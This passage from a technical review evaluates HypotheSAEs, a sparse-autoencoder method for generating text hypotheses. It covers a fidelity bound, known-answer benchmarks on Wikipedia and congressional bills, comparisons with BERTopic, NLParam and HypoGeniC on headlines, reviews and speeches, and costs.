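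The same argument works for the texts that don't fit the label and the texts where the latent is off. The same 18 and 8 texts cause any difference, but here they make up only 18 of 1,520 and 8 of 1,510. In general these two shares are

$$a \cdot \frac{\Pr[\hat{Z}=1]}{\Pr[Z=0]} \quad\text{and}\quad b \cdot \frac{\Pr[Z=1]}{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0]}.$$

If $p$ is the smaller of the two "off" probabilities, neither fraction can exceed $(1-p)/p$, so these averages differ by at most $m(1-p)/p$.

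A separation score is an "on" average minus an "off" average. The scores of label and latent can therefore differ by at most the sum of the two limits:

$$m + m\,\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{m}{p} = \delta.$$

Movva and colleagues state the result for the absolute value of the separation score, but the proof also covers the signed score. If a latent's score is larger than $\delta$, its label must predict the outcome in the same direction as the latent.

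The proof holds for any two yes-or-no properties, whether or not they involve language or SAEs. One of them can be a label applied by an error-prone annotator, as long as precision and recall are computed from that annotator's judgements.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The label in the example can do almost as badly as the bound allows. Suppose the outcome is winning or losing. All 80 texts that activate the latent win, all 18 that fit the label without activating the latent lose, and 1,064 of the remaining 1,502 win. The latent's separation score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Of the texts that fit the label, 80% win, compared with 71% of the others, so the label's score is 0.09. Precision and recall alone therefore can't give a much better guarantee.

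That case is contrived, because the label's mistakes are all on losing texts. If the outcome depended only on whether the latent was active, texts the label matched by mistake would win as often as any other text with the latent off. The label would then score 0.24, roughly the latent's score times the label's precision.

A label can also predict the outcome better than its latent does. Suppose the outcome depends only on the concept in the label, and the latent is just an imperfect detector of that concept. If the latent scored 0.30, its label would score 0.34.

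SAE latents are often imperfect detectors. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes absorption, in which a latent for mathematics stays off because a more specific latent for algebra is on. A text about algebra still fits the label "about mathematics", so it lowers the label's precision even though the label is right. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a related weakness of top-k SAEs, in which a latent can look coherent on its top examples and still switch off when someone rewords the text. In both cases the label may be a better guide to the concept than the latent.

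### The bound at realistic fidelity

F1 lies between precision and recall, so if a label has the average F1 of 0.84, at least one of the two is no higher than 0.84, and $m$ is at least 0.16. For a feature present in 5% of texts, $\delta$ is then at least 0.17. If a latent's separation score is below 0.17, there is no guarantee about its label.

The table compares this threshold with the absolute separation scores of the significant hypotheses, with star ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the labels' scores, which are a rough stand-in for the latents' scores.

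| Dataset | Range of separation scores | Hypotheses above 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.09 to 0.26 | 1 of 15 |
| Speeches | 0.01 to 0.45 | 8 of 15 |
| Reviews | 0.28 to 0.63 | 15 of 15 |

The bound is nearly useless for headlines. A latent with a separation score of 0.16, like the surprise label's, would need precision and recall above 0.85 for any guarantee, and above 0.92 to guarantee half its score. The comparison is also loose, because the headline latents were chosen on differences between paired headlines, while the proposition is about single texts.

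The threshold is higher for common features. In the speeches, the label "criticizes government policies or actions" has a separation score of 0.29 in favour of Democrats and an AUC of 0.63. These figures imply that the label fits at least about a third of speeches. The denominator is then about two thirds, which raises $\delta$ to at least 0.24.

Movva and colleagues suspect that similar results hold for other measures of predictive power, such as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a predictor explains. A standard fact about correlations gives such a result, but the label is certain to correlate with the outcome only if the squared correlation between label and latent, plus the squared correlation between latent and outcome, exceeds 1. In the example with 1,600 texts, the correlation between label and latent is 0.84, which is 0.71 when squared. So the latent would have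 to explain more than 29% of the variation in the outcome by itself, far more than one feature of a headline is likely to explain.

The held-out test measures each label's predictive power directly, so none of this counts against the hypotheses themselves. The proposition gives a reason to expect that searching among latents will find good labels.

### Measured fidelity is a different quantity

Even these calculations are generous, because they use an F1 score from the fidelity test, which leaves out every text where the latent is off. The proposition requires precision and recall over all texts.

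Precision can be much lower once those texts are included. Suppose a latent is active on 500 of 10,000 reviews and its label fits 450 of them. If the label also fits 2% of the other 9,500 reviews, that adds 190 false matches, and the precision is 450/640, or 0.70. For a latent active on only 100 reviews, the same rates give a precision of 0.31. The fidelity score could also be too low, since a label may do better on ordinary texts than on the weakly activating ones.

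The weak texts cause another mismatch. If $Z$ counts any positive activation as "on", the label should cover these texts, but a label scores higher on fidelity if it excludes them. A label with a perfect F1 score would miss the bottom tenth of active texts, so its recall could be at most about 0.9. A higher threshold would avoid this conflict, but the result would then depend on texts in the middle of the range, which the fidelity test doesn't sample with its default settings.

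The current code tests labels on the texts with the highest activations and on texts with zero activation. Movva lets users rank labels by precision, recall or correlation instead of F1, but the sample has too few zero-activation texts to measure precision. Suppose the label with a precision of 0.70 fits 45 of 50 top texts and one of 50 zero-activation texts (a rate of 2%). Its F1 score on this sample would be 0.94.

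Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by checking whether the score drops when a correct label becomes far too narrow or far too broad. Only five passed, including F1. Scores based on a mix of top-activating and random examples failed, so a sound formula can still give misleading results on a skewed sample.

Research on token-level SAEs has a more extreme version of this problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studies a common test in which a language model sees short passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens match a latent's label. The software that builds the test tends to mark more tokens in the passages that should fail. A simple rule that used only the marks averaged 90% accuracy across matching and non-matching passages for 500 GPT-2 latents, while the language models that read the labels averaged 84%.

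Chen found that the level of a score is weak evidence about the label, but did not find that the resulting rankings were wrong. HypotheSAEs marks no tokens, so this shortcut doesn't apply to it. But its F1 scores also depend on how the test texts were chosen, so they are unreliable inputs to the bound.

Researchers could measure the right quantities, precision and recall, for all the labels at any threshold with little extra work. The final test already annotates every held-out text with every label, so they would only need to compute the latents' activations on the same texts.

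### Do more faithful labels predict better?

Movva and colleagues tested the idea behind the proposition on restaurant reviews. They selected 20 latents with the lasso and had GPT-4o write ten candidate labels for each, using different example texts every time. They scored each candidate's fidelity in the usual way, then made two sets of 20 labels, one with the highest-scoring label for each latent and one with the lowest-scoring. GPT-4o-mini then annotated all 10,000 held-out reviews with both sets.

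| | Highest-fidelity labels | Lowest-fidelity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Joint $R^2$ with star rating | 0.76 | 0.61 |

For 17 of the 20 latents, the more faithful label also had the higher $R^2$ by itself (p = 0.002). For one latent, the best label was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", with an $R^2$ of 0.10. The worst label, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, had an $R^2$ of 0.003, which is not significantly different from zero. This may be because some restaurants fix the problem and earn a good review, while others respond badly.

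This is good evidence that fidelity matters, because both sets describe the same latents and only the wording differs. It also shows that the F1 score is useful for choosing between labels, even though it is computed on a skewed sample. But the gap between the best and worst of ten candidates is larger than the gap a researcher normally faces. The published method picks the best of three, and on the speeches, using the first label without any check gave almost equally good results.

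The low-fidelity labels also predicted ratings surprisingly well, together explaining 61% of the variation. A typical one had an F1 below 0.67, which is what a label with no content would get in the fidelity test by fitting every text. Many of these labels probably described some kind of complaint, and most complaints go with low ratings whether or not they match the latent. This is consistent with the proposition, which implies that faithful labels of strong latents predict the outcome, but not that unfaithful ones fail to.

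The experiment measured $R^2$, while the proposition is about separation scores. Like AUC, $R^2$ can be low for a rare feature with a high separation score. In the main results for reviews, the label about food poisoning has a separation score of 2.32 stars but an $R^2$ of 0.02. Some of the advantage of the high-fidelity labels could therefore come from applying to more reviews, without separating good ratings from bad ones any more sharply. The experiment also used reviews, the dataset with the largest separation scores, where the bound is most informative. Movva and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on headlines, where the bound guarantees almost nothing and experimental evidence would be most useful.

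## Tests where the right answers are known

With real outcomes, researchers can check whether a hypothesis predicts them but not what the method missed, because nobody has a full list of what makes people click. Movva and colleagues therefore also built three tests whose answers they chose themselves. They took texts that people had already sorted into topics, picked a few topics, and set the outcome to 1 for texts in any of them and 0 for all others. Each method receives only the texts and outcomes, and succeeds if its hypotheses name the chosen topics.

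The first two tests use Wikipedia articles, which the site's editors sort into topics at three levels, for example media and drama, then television, then episodes of The Simpsons. The third uses bills from Congress between 2007 and 2017, with topics such as the tax code. Movva and colleagues use the most specific topics, drop those with fewer than 100 texts, and choose the most common of the rest.

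| | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 11,979 | 11,979 | About 21,000 |
| Topics in the whole corpus | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Texts with outcome 1 | 1,771 (15%) | 4,190 (35%) | 5,038 (24%) |
| SAE size $(M, k)$ | (32, 4) | (64, 4) | (64, 4) |

Each corpus has 2,000 texts set aside for tuning and 2,000 for the final test. With this split, each of the five Wikipedia topics has about 60 held-out articles.

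### Matching and scoring

Every method must return the same number of hypotheses as there are chosen topics. GPT-4o-mini annotates the held-out texts for each hypothesis, and Movva and colleagues correlate these annotations with membership in each topic. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall one-to-one pairing of hypotheses with topics.

A method gains nothing by finding the same topic twice, because each topic can be paired with only one hypothesis. Suppose a method returns two hypotheses about highways and none about battles. Their correlations with the road topic are 0.8 and 0.7, and their correlations with the battle topic are both about zero. The best pairing matches the first hypothesis with roads and the second with battles, so the second scores almost nothing.

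Three scores follow:

- F1 measures how well a hypothesis's annotations agree with membership of its paired topic, averaged over the pairs. Unlike fidelity, it compares the label with the true answer and ignores the latent.
- Wording similarity is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the hypothesis and the topic are the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0), averaged over five judgements per pair and then over the pairs.
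- AUC measures how well all the hypotheses together predict the outcome. It also rewards hypotheses that predict without matching any topic.

### The results

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters text embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from example texts and their outcomes.

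| Test | Score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Wording | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| | AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | Wording | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| | AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, 5 topics | F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
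| | Wording | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| | AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs has the highest score in eight of the nine rows. Its lead over NLParam and HypoGeniC is too large to be due to sampling chance, but its lead over BERTopic is less certain. Movva and colleagues report in their abstract an F1 advantage of at least 0.06, averaged over the three tests. On bills alone the advantage is 0.02, and they give no margins of error.

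BERTopic's win on wording is just as fragile. With five topics, changing one pair from "related" to "same" raises the average by 0.1, which is the gap between 0.78 and 0.88.

On the five Wikipedia topics, BERTopic returned overlapping hypotheses about state highways, as in the highway example, and missed the topic of battles.

### The five Wikipedia topics

All five HypotheSAEs hypotheses were at least related to a chosen topic:

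| True topic | Recovered label | F1 | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of The Simpsons | Episodes of The Simpsons television show | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | A New York State Route | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | Hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Musical performers, groups and composers | A rock band or a musical act | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Battles and conflicts since 1800 | A historical battle | 0.36 | 0.5 |

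The Simpsons label matches its topic almost perfectly. The road label is too narrow, because the topic also includes roads outside New York. If every article that fits the label belongs to the topic, an F1 of 0.71 means the label covers about 55% of the topic.

The battle label is too broad because it has no starting date. If it covers every modern battle, an F1 of 0.36 means only about 22% of the articles that fit the label belong to the topic. The rest could be about older battles, or ships, generals and regiments with a battle in their history.

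GPT-4o counted the hurricane label as the same as its topic, although the label doesn't mention the Atlantic. If the label fit every article about Atlantic storms, then by the same arithmetic, at most about 35% of the articles it fit would be about those storms. So the hurricane label is better by wording score, but the road label is better by F1.

A researcher who read these five labels would get a fair idea of how the outcome was defined, but would get several of its boundaries wrong. This may be partly because the SAE is small. It has 32 latents for a corpus with 69 topics, so not every topic can have its own latent.

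### Why this is an easy kind of outcome

Each article belongs to exactly one topic at the finest level, so the outcome is just a sum:

$$y = t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4 + t_5,$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if the article belongs to chosen topic $j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula has no noise and no interactions, and a sum of separate contributions is exactly what the lasso looks for.

The contributions are also very large. Every article in a chosen topic has outcome 1, compared with about 12% of the articles outside it. A topic of average size therefore has a separation score of 0.88, while the highest score among the significant headline hypotheses is 0.26. A signal this strong makes the bound on labels useful. If a latent matched a topic exactly and its label had a precision and recall of only 0.5, the label would still have a separation score of at least 0.36.

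HypotheSAEs also has few latents to choose from in the Wikipedia test. It selects five out of 32, compared with 20 out of 4,096 for the speeches in Congress. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that the method could pick out a faint predictor from thousands of candidates.

Topics also suit SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the top-k SAE as a simplified topic model. If this is right, such an SAE should be best at finding topics. BERTopic also groups texts by their embeddings, so its strong results fit this explanation.

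Movva and colleagues set every method to return the right number of answers, but they tuned only HypotheSAEs' labels to the breadth of the known topics. For bills, they labeled each latent using strong examples drawn from the top half of its positive activations. They compare this to choosing BERTopic's minimum cluster size, but they chose that size by how well the resulting topics predicted the outcome, not by how broad the true topics were. This difference could account for some of HypotheSAEs' lead over BERTopic.

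The design probably also puts HypoGeniC at a disadvantage. A language model that compares examples will tend to look for something the positive ones share, but an article about a hurricane and one about The Simpsons have nothing relevant in common. General knowledge doesn't help either, because the list of topics is arbitrary. With clicks or star ratings, by contrast, the model can start from plausible guesses about what people like.

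The tests show that the steps work together when the signal is strong. In the Wikipedia corpus, the outcome depends on five topics and not on the other 64, and none of the five hypotheses was about one of those 64.

### Tone and style

None of the three tests has an outcome that depends on how a text is written, which is what researchers who study headlines mostly want to know about. Jiang and colleagues tested this with their SAE on token activations. They had one language model answer the same questions in different tones, to keep the topics the same, and compared the latents that best distinguished each set of answers with the tone they had requested. On the same wording scale, but with GPT-5 as the judge, the average score was 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for film descriptions sorted by genre.

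At least one SAE method can detect tone, although some of the matches are indirect. For answers in an "organized" tone, one of the top latents was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. A reader who didn't already know the tone might not have guessed it from that latent.

Jiang and colleagues also planted combinations of features. They added ten generated texts to 990 ordinary ones, for example Croatian texts full of emojis or conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. They then looked for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had labels with dissimilar meanings, and the planted pairs were among those they found. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. However, the SAE method returns many pairs, and someone has to read them and decide which matter.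 The test also checks only whether features occur together, not whether they interact in the statistical sense, where one feature changes another's effect on the outcome.

These results may not carry over to HypotheSAEs, which starts from a single embedding of the whole text. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked 1,000 tweets and Reddit arguments for features ranging from topic to metaphor. GPT-4o's annotations agreed with the experts' at an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for a classifier based on OpenAI embeddings. The embedding classifier did as well as language models on topics and exclamations, but much worse on sentiment, politically charged language and metaphor.

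Weak embeddings could stop HypotheSAEs from proposing a label about metaphor. They wouldn't affect the test of such a label once proposed, because a language model makes the final annotations. The Wikipedia and bills tests can't reveal this weakness because they cover only topics.

### Later benchmarks

In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough set of known-answer tests for text. For the synthetic tasks, they choose some features, use a formula or a decision tree to generate outcomes from them, and have a language model write texts that express the features. In the college admission task, the true rule might be that students with an A in maths and at least one publication get in.

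The main score multiplies the share of true features that a method finds by how accurately it describes their effects. A method that finds three of four features and describes their effects with an average accuracy of 0.8 scores $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

Liu and colleagues can also make the tasks harder in ways that the Wikipedia and bills tests don't, by flipping some outcomes at random, combining features into rules, or hiding features in indirect wording. In the easiest setting, with one true feature and no noise, HypoGeniC with the best of four language models scored 93.8%. The same model's score fell to 40.0% with noisier outcomes and to 38.3% with more irrelevant features. Rules that combined two features caused little difficulty, but the best model scored only 38.8% on rules that combined three or four. The language models were from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably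 do better.

Prior knowledge strongly affected the scores. With no data, language models scored above 50% on the easiest admission and shoe-sales tasks, but below 20% on tasks about elections and personality. When Liu and colleagues reversed the admission rules, so that an F in maths got a student admitted, the average score on the more complex versions fell below 15%. An SAE learns its latents without assumptions about the outcome, so reversed rules should in principle not lower its score. Testing this would be informative, but none of the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared uses an SAE.

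Sengupta and colleagues ran HypotheSAEs on HypoBench, but only on five of its real-world tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, where nobody knows the right answers. They measured how accurately the hypotheses predicted the outcome. When GPT-4o made the predictions, accuracy over ten test sets averaged 70% with hypotheses from HypotheSAEs and 76% with those from HypoGeniC. GPT-4o averaged 72% when it reasoned about each text without hypotheses or examples.

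These tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples each, very few for training an SAE. On speeches in Congress, with 40,000 training examples, HypotheSAEs scored slightly higher than HypoGeniC (73.9% vs. 72.6%). The results suggest that HypotheSAEs is a poor choice for small datasets, but they don't show how many true predictors it misses.

Other benchmarks have the same gap. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) planted 18 features in 200 generated cover letters, including graded ones such as years of experience and fluency of prose. Its method, in which a language model compares letters in pairs, recovered every target feature, while direct prompting missed some and merged others. The dataset didn't include an outcome, and 200 letters would be too few to train a useful SAE.

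*DiscoveryBench* (2024) and *Searching for What Matters* (2026) also have known answers. The second has 351 planted effects, including interactions and effects that hold only in some subgroups. But both use tables whose columns already name the variables, so neither tests whether a method can find features in text.

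## Comparison with language-model prompting and topic models

Movva and colleagues also compared HypotheSAEs with the same three methods (BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC) on their three real datasets, generating 20 hypotheses per dataset with each method. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were significant on held-out texts, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC.

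### The three datasets

The headlines come from the Upworthy archive, which contains 14,128 experiments with at least two headlines, excluding a period with suspect randomisation. Each experiment supplies one pair, its most and least clicked headlines, which differ more in click rate than two random ones would. But when all the headlines in an experiment do about equally well, the winner is determined by noise, so no method could get every pair right.

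The reviews come from a Yelp dataset of 4.72 million restaurant reviews. Movva and colleagues drew 200,000 of them at random for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final test. The outcome is the reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. It is the easiest of the three outcomes to predict because the reviewer usually expresses the same opinion in the text and the rating.

The speeches come from the 109th Congress, which sat from January 2005 to January 2007, and the outcome is the speaker's party. The researchers dropped speeches under 250 characters and cut long ones into chunks, which left 114,000 chunks for training, 16,000 for tuning and 12,000 for the final test. About 52% of the chunks are from Republicans. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout, which affects who handles routine business on the floor.

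Only the headlines come from a randomised experiment, so a hypothesis about reviews or speeches describes how the texts differ but does not show what would happen if someone rewrote them.

### How the rivals work

BERTopic is the closest of the three to HypotheSAEs. It computes an embedding for each text, clusters the embeddings, and finds the words that characterise each cluster (Grootendorst, 2022). A word scores highly if it is common in the cluster and rare elsewhere. To get hypotheses, Movva and colleagues used the lasso to pick the 20 clusters that best predict the outcome. They then showed GPT-4o each cluster's top words, ten of its texts and ten texts from other clusters, and asked it to label the cluster.

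BERTopic and SAEs both learn candidate predictors without using the outcome. The main difference is that BERTopic puts each text in one cluster, while an SAE can activate several latents for it. BERTopic therefore has to group a review that complains about a cold pizza and a rude waiter with either the pizza reviews or the rude-waiter reviews.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) introduced NLParam, a method for fitting statistical models whose parameters are statements in words. In this comparison, a small neural network predicts the outcome from the embeddings through a layer of 20 units, and a language model proposes three candidate labels for each unit. NLParam then annotates every training text with each candidate and keeps a label only if it improves the prediction. It repeats this for ten rounds. Unlike HypotheSAEs, it therefore tests during the search whether the labels themselves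 predict the outcome. But it trains the units only to predict the outcome, so the training does not favor units with a single meaning.

HypoGeniC, described in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), generates hypotheses by prompting a language model, without using embeddings. The model reads a description of the task and some examples with their outcomes, then proposes hypotheses. It tests these on further examples and writes new hypotheses based on the ones it got wrong. A bandit rule decides which hypotheses to keep using, favouring those that have predicted well so far while also trying those that have been tested on few examples.

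### Results by dataset

| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: significant, of 20 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Headlines: joint AUC | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Reviews: significant, of 20 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Reviews: joint $R^2$ | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Speeches: significant, of 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Speeches: joint AUC | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
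| Total significant, of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs' lead varies a lot between datasets. On headlines, it has three times as many significant hypotheses as the next best method, but on reviews it has only three more than two of the other methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BERTopic has only one significant hypothesis on headlines, as expected of a topic model, since both headlines in a pair will often fall in the same cluster.

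HypotheSAEs has a much smaller lead in prediction than in the number of significant hypotheses. On headlines, it finds 15 to NLParam's 5, but its AUC is only 0.03 higher. On speeches, HypoGeniC finds a third as many as HypotheSAEs, yet its AUC is within 0.03. Most of the additional hypotheses therefore seem to be real but weak predictors, or to overlap with stronger ones.

The SAE doesn't account for all of the lead. When Movva and colleagues removed it but kept the rest of their procedure, the best version still had 30 significant hypotheses, more than any of the three competing methods.

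### What each method finds

The table gives one significant hypothesis per method and dataset, with its separation score. Review scores are in stars. For speeches, positive scores indicate Republicans and negative scores indicate Democrats.

| | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Asks a question directly to the reader (−0.12) | Mentions dishonest or unethical business practices (−2.48) | Criticizes tax breaks or advantages for the wealthy (−0.44) |
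| BERTopic | Emotional reactions to short, impactful videos (0.15) | Complains about issues with delivery orders (−2.20) | Discusses the Darfur conflict and international intervention (−0.30) |
| NLParam | Uses a play on words or puns (−0.09) | Mentions long wait times to receive service (−1.70) | Expresses strong patriotism (0.09) |
| HypoGeniC | Implies a personal story or anecdote that invites curiosity (0.15) | Expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience (−2.42) | Emphasizes the need for government accountability (−0.37) |

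BERTopic's hypotheses mostly describe what a text is about. For reviews, they include separate hypotheses for complaints about sushi, pizza, Chinese food, Italian food and breakfast. NLParam and HypoGeniC tend to produce hypotheses about broad qualities such as emotional language, while those from HypotheSAEs are usually more concrete.

The methods agree on the most obvious patterns in headlines. HypotheSAEs, NLParam and HypoGeniC all find that questions get fewer clicks, and both HypotheSAEs and NLParam find that surprise gets more. Of the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, about nine have no clear counterpart among the other methods' significant ones. For example, headlines about embarrassing situations get more clicks, and those about politicians, environmental problems or collective responsibility get fewer. This is the best evidence in the comparison that HypotheSAEs finds predictors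 the other methods miss. A regression on the hypotheses of all four methods would show how much these nine add.

HypotheSAEs found no significant review hypothesis about waiting, though the other three methods each found one that mentions it. HypoGeniC's hypothesis, about complaints of long waits for food or service, explains 30% of the variation in ratings by itself.

HypotheSAEs loses on only one score, the $R^2$ for reviews, where it gets 0.76 and HypoGeniC gets 0.78. Movva and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses there basically restate the rating. "Expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" explains 67% of the variation in stars, but it is already obvious that disappointed customers give low ratings. A restaurant owner would learn much more from HypotheSAEs' label about food poisoning, even though it explains far less of the variation.

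This criticism also applies to some of HypotheSAEs' own results. Its strongest review hypothesis, dissatisfaction with service, staff or management, has an $R^2$ of 0.61 but is nearly as generic. In the speeches, one of its best predictors of a Democratic speaker is "criticizes Republican leadership or policies".

### What the count measures

The count of significant hypotheses is meant to reward breadth. Movva and colleagues argue that breadth is useful because a longer list is more likely to include a hypothesis that connects to a theory or suggests a new study. But some lists are less broad than their counts suggest. Six of the 15 significant review hypotheses from HypotheSAEs are about bad staff or service:

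- issues with staff communication or behaviour
- dissatisfaction with service, staff or management
- rude or aggressive staff
- criticism of the staff's behaviour or attitude
- rude or unprofessional staff or management
- a specific instance of poor customer service

With 10,000 held-out reviews, even small differences between such labels can be statistically significant. A review that fits all six labels is probably angrier than one that fits two, so together the labels may work as a rough scale of severity. Using them together improves the prediction, but a researcher would count the six labels as one finding.

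On reviews, grouping near-duplicates by subject leaves about 8 distinct findings for HypotheSAEs, 7 for HypoGeniC, 9 for NLParam and 11 for BERTopic. The exact numbers depend on how strictly one groups, but HypotheSAEs clearly loses its lead. Repetition matters much less on headlines, where only the two labels about surprise clearly overlap.

The count also doesn't distinguish strong predictors from weak ones. Two of HypotheSAEs' significant speech hypotheses, about economic growth and about freedom or liberty, have an AUC that rounds to 0.50. So do four of BERTopic's ten, though some of these are strong but rare predictors. For example, the one about Asian Pacific American communities has a separation score of −0.36.

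The test resembles the way HypotheSAEs and BERTopic choose their candidates, since the lasso they use also favours features that predict well together. HypoGeniC rewards hypotheses that predict well, but doesn't seem to discourage repetition much. Three of its 12 significant review hypotheses are about poor service, and two are about wanting to return or recommend the place. A low count of significant hypotheses for HypoGeniC therefore partly reflects its different goal.

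### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

All the methods that needed embeddings used the same ones, and every method used GPT-4o-mini for the final annotations. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini, the default in its code, to propose its hypotheses, while the other methods used GPT-4o to write their labels. This put HypoGeniC at a disadvantage, because all its hypotheses come from the language model.

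NLParam and HypoGeniC were also given less data than HypotheSAEs. Both annotate training texts during the search, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts to keep costs within about 50 times those of HypotheSAEs. This gave them a tenth of the reviews and less than a fifth of the speeches. The limit is still far above the 4,748 texts used in NLParam's original experiments and the 200 used in HypoGeniC's. It can't explain the gap on headlines, which is the largest, because all of the roughly 8,800 training pairs fit within it.

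HypoGeniC's low count is probably not due to GPT-4o-mini alone. In a later comparison, Sengupta and colleagues ran HypoGeniC with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that proposed hypotheses about as well as GPT-4o in their tests. HypoGeniC again had only 3 significant hypotheses on headlines and 5 on speeches, while HypotheSAEs, with the same model for labels and annotations, had 12 on each. Over ten tasks, two of them with images, HypotheSAEs had 76 significant hypotheses and HypoGeniC had 37.

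### Ratings by researchers

A significant hypothesis isn't necessarily useful, so Movva and colleagues asked three computational social scientists from outside the project to rate the significant hypotheses on headlines and speeches. The raters saw the hypotheses in random order and answered yes or no to whether each was helpful and whether it was interpretable. A hypothesis was helpful if it aided understanding of the outcome and was worth exploring further. It was interpretable if it was clear and a reader could apply it to new texts without ambiguity.

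By majority vote, 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were rated helpful and 29 were rated interpretable. Twenty-three were rated both, compared with 7 for BERTopic, the next-best method.

Much of that gap comes from the earlier count of significant hypotheses. BERTopic had only 11 on these two datasets, and 64% of them passed both checks, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs. That difference is small for samples of this size. The ratings show that HypotheSAEs didn't get its higher count by producing vague or useless hypotheses. But the raters judged each hypothesis separately, so a near-duplicate would pass as easily as the original. They also didn't rate hypotheses from the reviews, which have the most near-duplicates.

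### Costs

The table shows what it cost to generate 20 hypotheses about the speeches, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs without the fidelity check | 8 minutes | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 15.1 hours | $69.92 |

HypotheSAEs is faster and cheaper than NLParam and HypoGeniC on large datasets because its number of annotations is fixed. It checks three labels for each of 20 latents on 200 texts, which makes 12,000 annotations. For the other two methods, the number grows with the training set. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either of them on all 200,000 training reviews would take 78 hours and cost more than $500, while HypotheSAEs takes 20 minutes and costs about $1.

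These figures exclude the cost of the final test, which is the same for every method. Annotating 12,000 held-out speeches with 20 labels takes 240,000 annotations, or about $22 if each uses as many tokens as in the fidelity check. A complete study of the speeches would then cost about $23 with HypotheSAEs, $33 with HypoGeniC and $92 with NLParam. The $10 difference between HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC would hardly affect the choice between them, and the hours saved probably matter more.

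Annotation has also become cheaper. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) put the cost of rating 100,000 full-text sermons on ten attributes at $43 with GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model they list, and $1,083 with GPT-5. Judging 1,024 labels on all 200,000 training reviews would cost about $9,000 at the GPT-5-nano rate, and probably less because reviews are shorter than sermons. A well-funded project could therefore now search among labels directly, though an SAE does the equivalent search for almost nothing.

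### Newer language-model methods and agents

The sermon estimate comes from work on GABRIEL, a free software toolkit for using GPT models to rate, classify and compare large numbers of texts. One of its functions looks for features that distinguish two groups of texts. OpenAI's *GABRIEL* page gives five-star and one-star reviews as an example, so the function is a direct alternative to HypotheSAEs for outcomes with two values.

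Asirvatham and colleagues tested GPT on more than 1,000 classification and rating tasks that people had also annotated, and found its annotations generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators. This supports using language models for annotation, but doesn't show how well they discover features that nobody has named.

They also discuss the risk that an annotator model may infer an attribute from related clues without finding it in the text. For example, it might label a speech as criticising tax breaks for the wealthy because the speech sounds Democratic, which would make the hypothesis look more predictive than it is. Their tests suggest that GPT doesn't rely on such inferences. If GPT-4o-mini did, the counts above would be too high for all four methods, but the ranking might still be right.

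Several recent systems use language-model agents that write code and run statistical tests. One of them, AutoDiscovery, searches for hypotheses whose results would most change a language model's beliefs. Sengupta and colleagues place these systems among methods that need features defined in advance, which makes them suitable for a table of named variables but not for a collection of headlines.

Their own system, ExperiGen, does start from raw text. One agent reads five random examples and proposes a hypothesis. A second agent chooses how to measure the feature, annotates the texts or computes the feature with code, runs a statistical test and returns the result. The first agent then revises the hypothesis, for instance by narrowing it or specifying a control, and the cycle repeats several times. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank, and each new proposal must differ from those already there.

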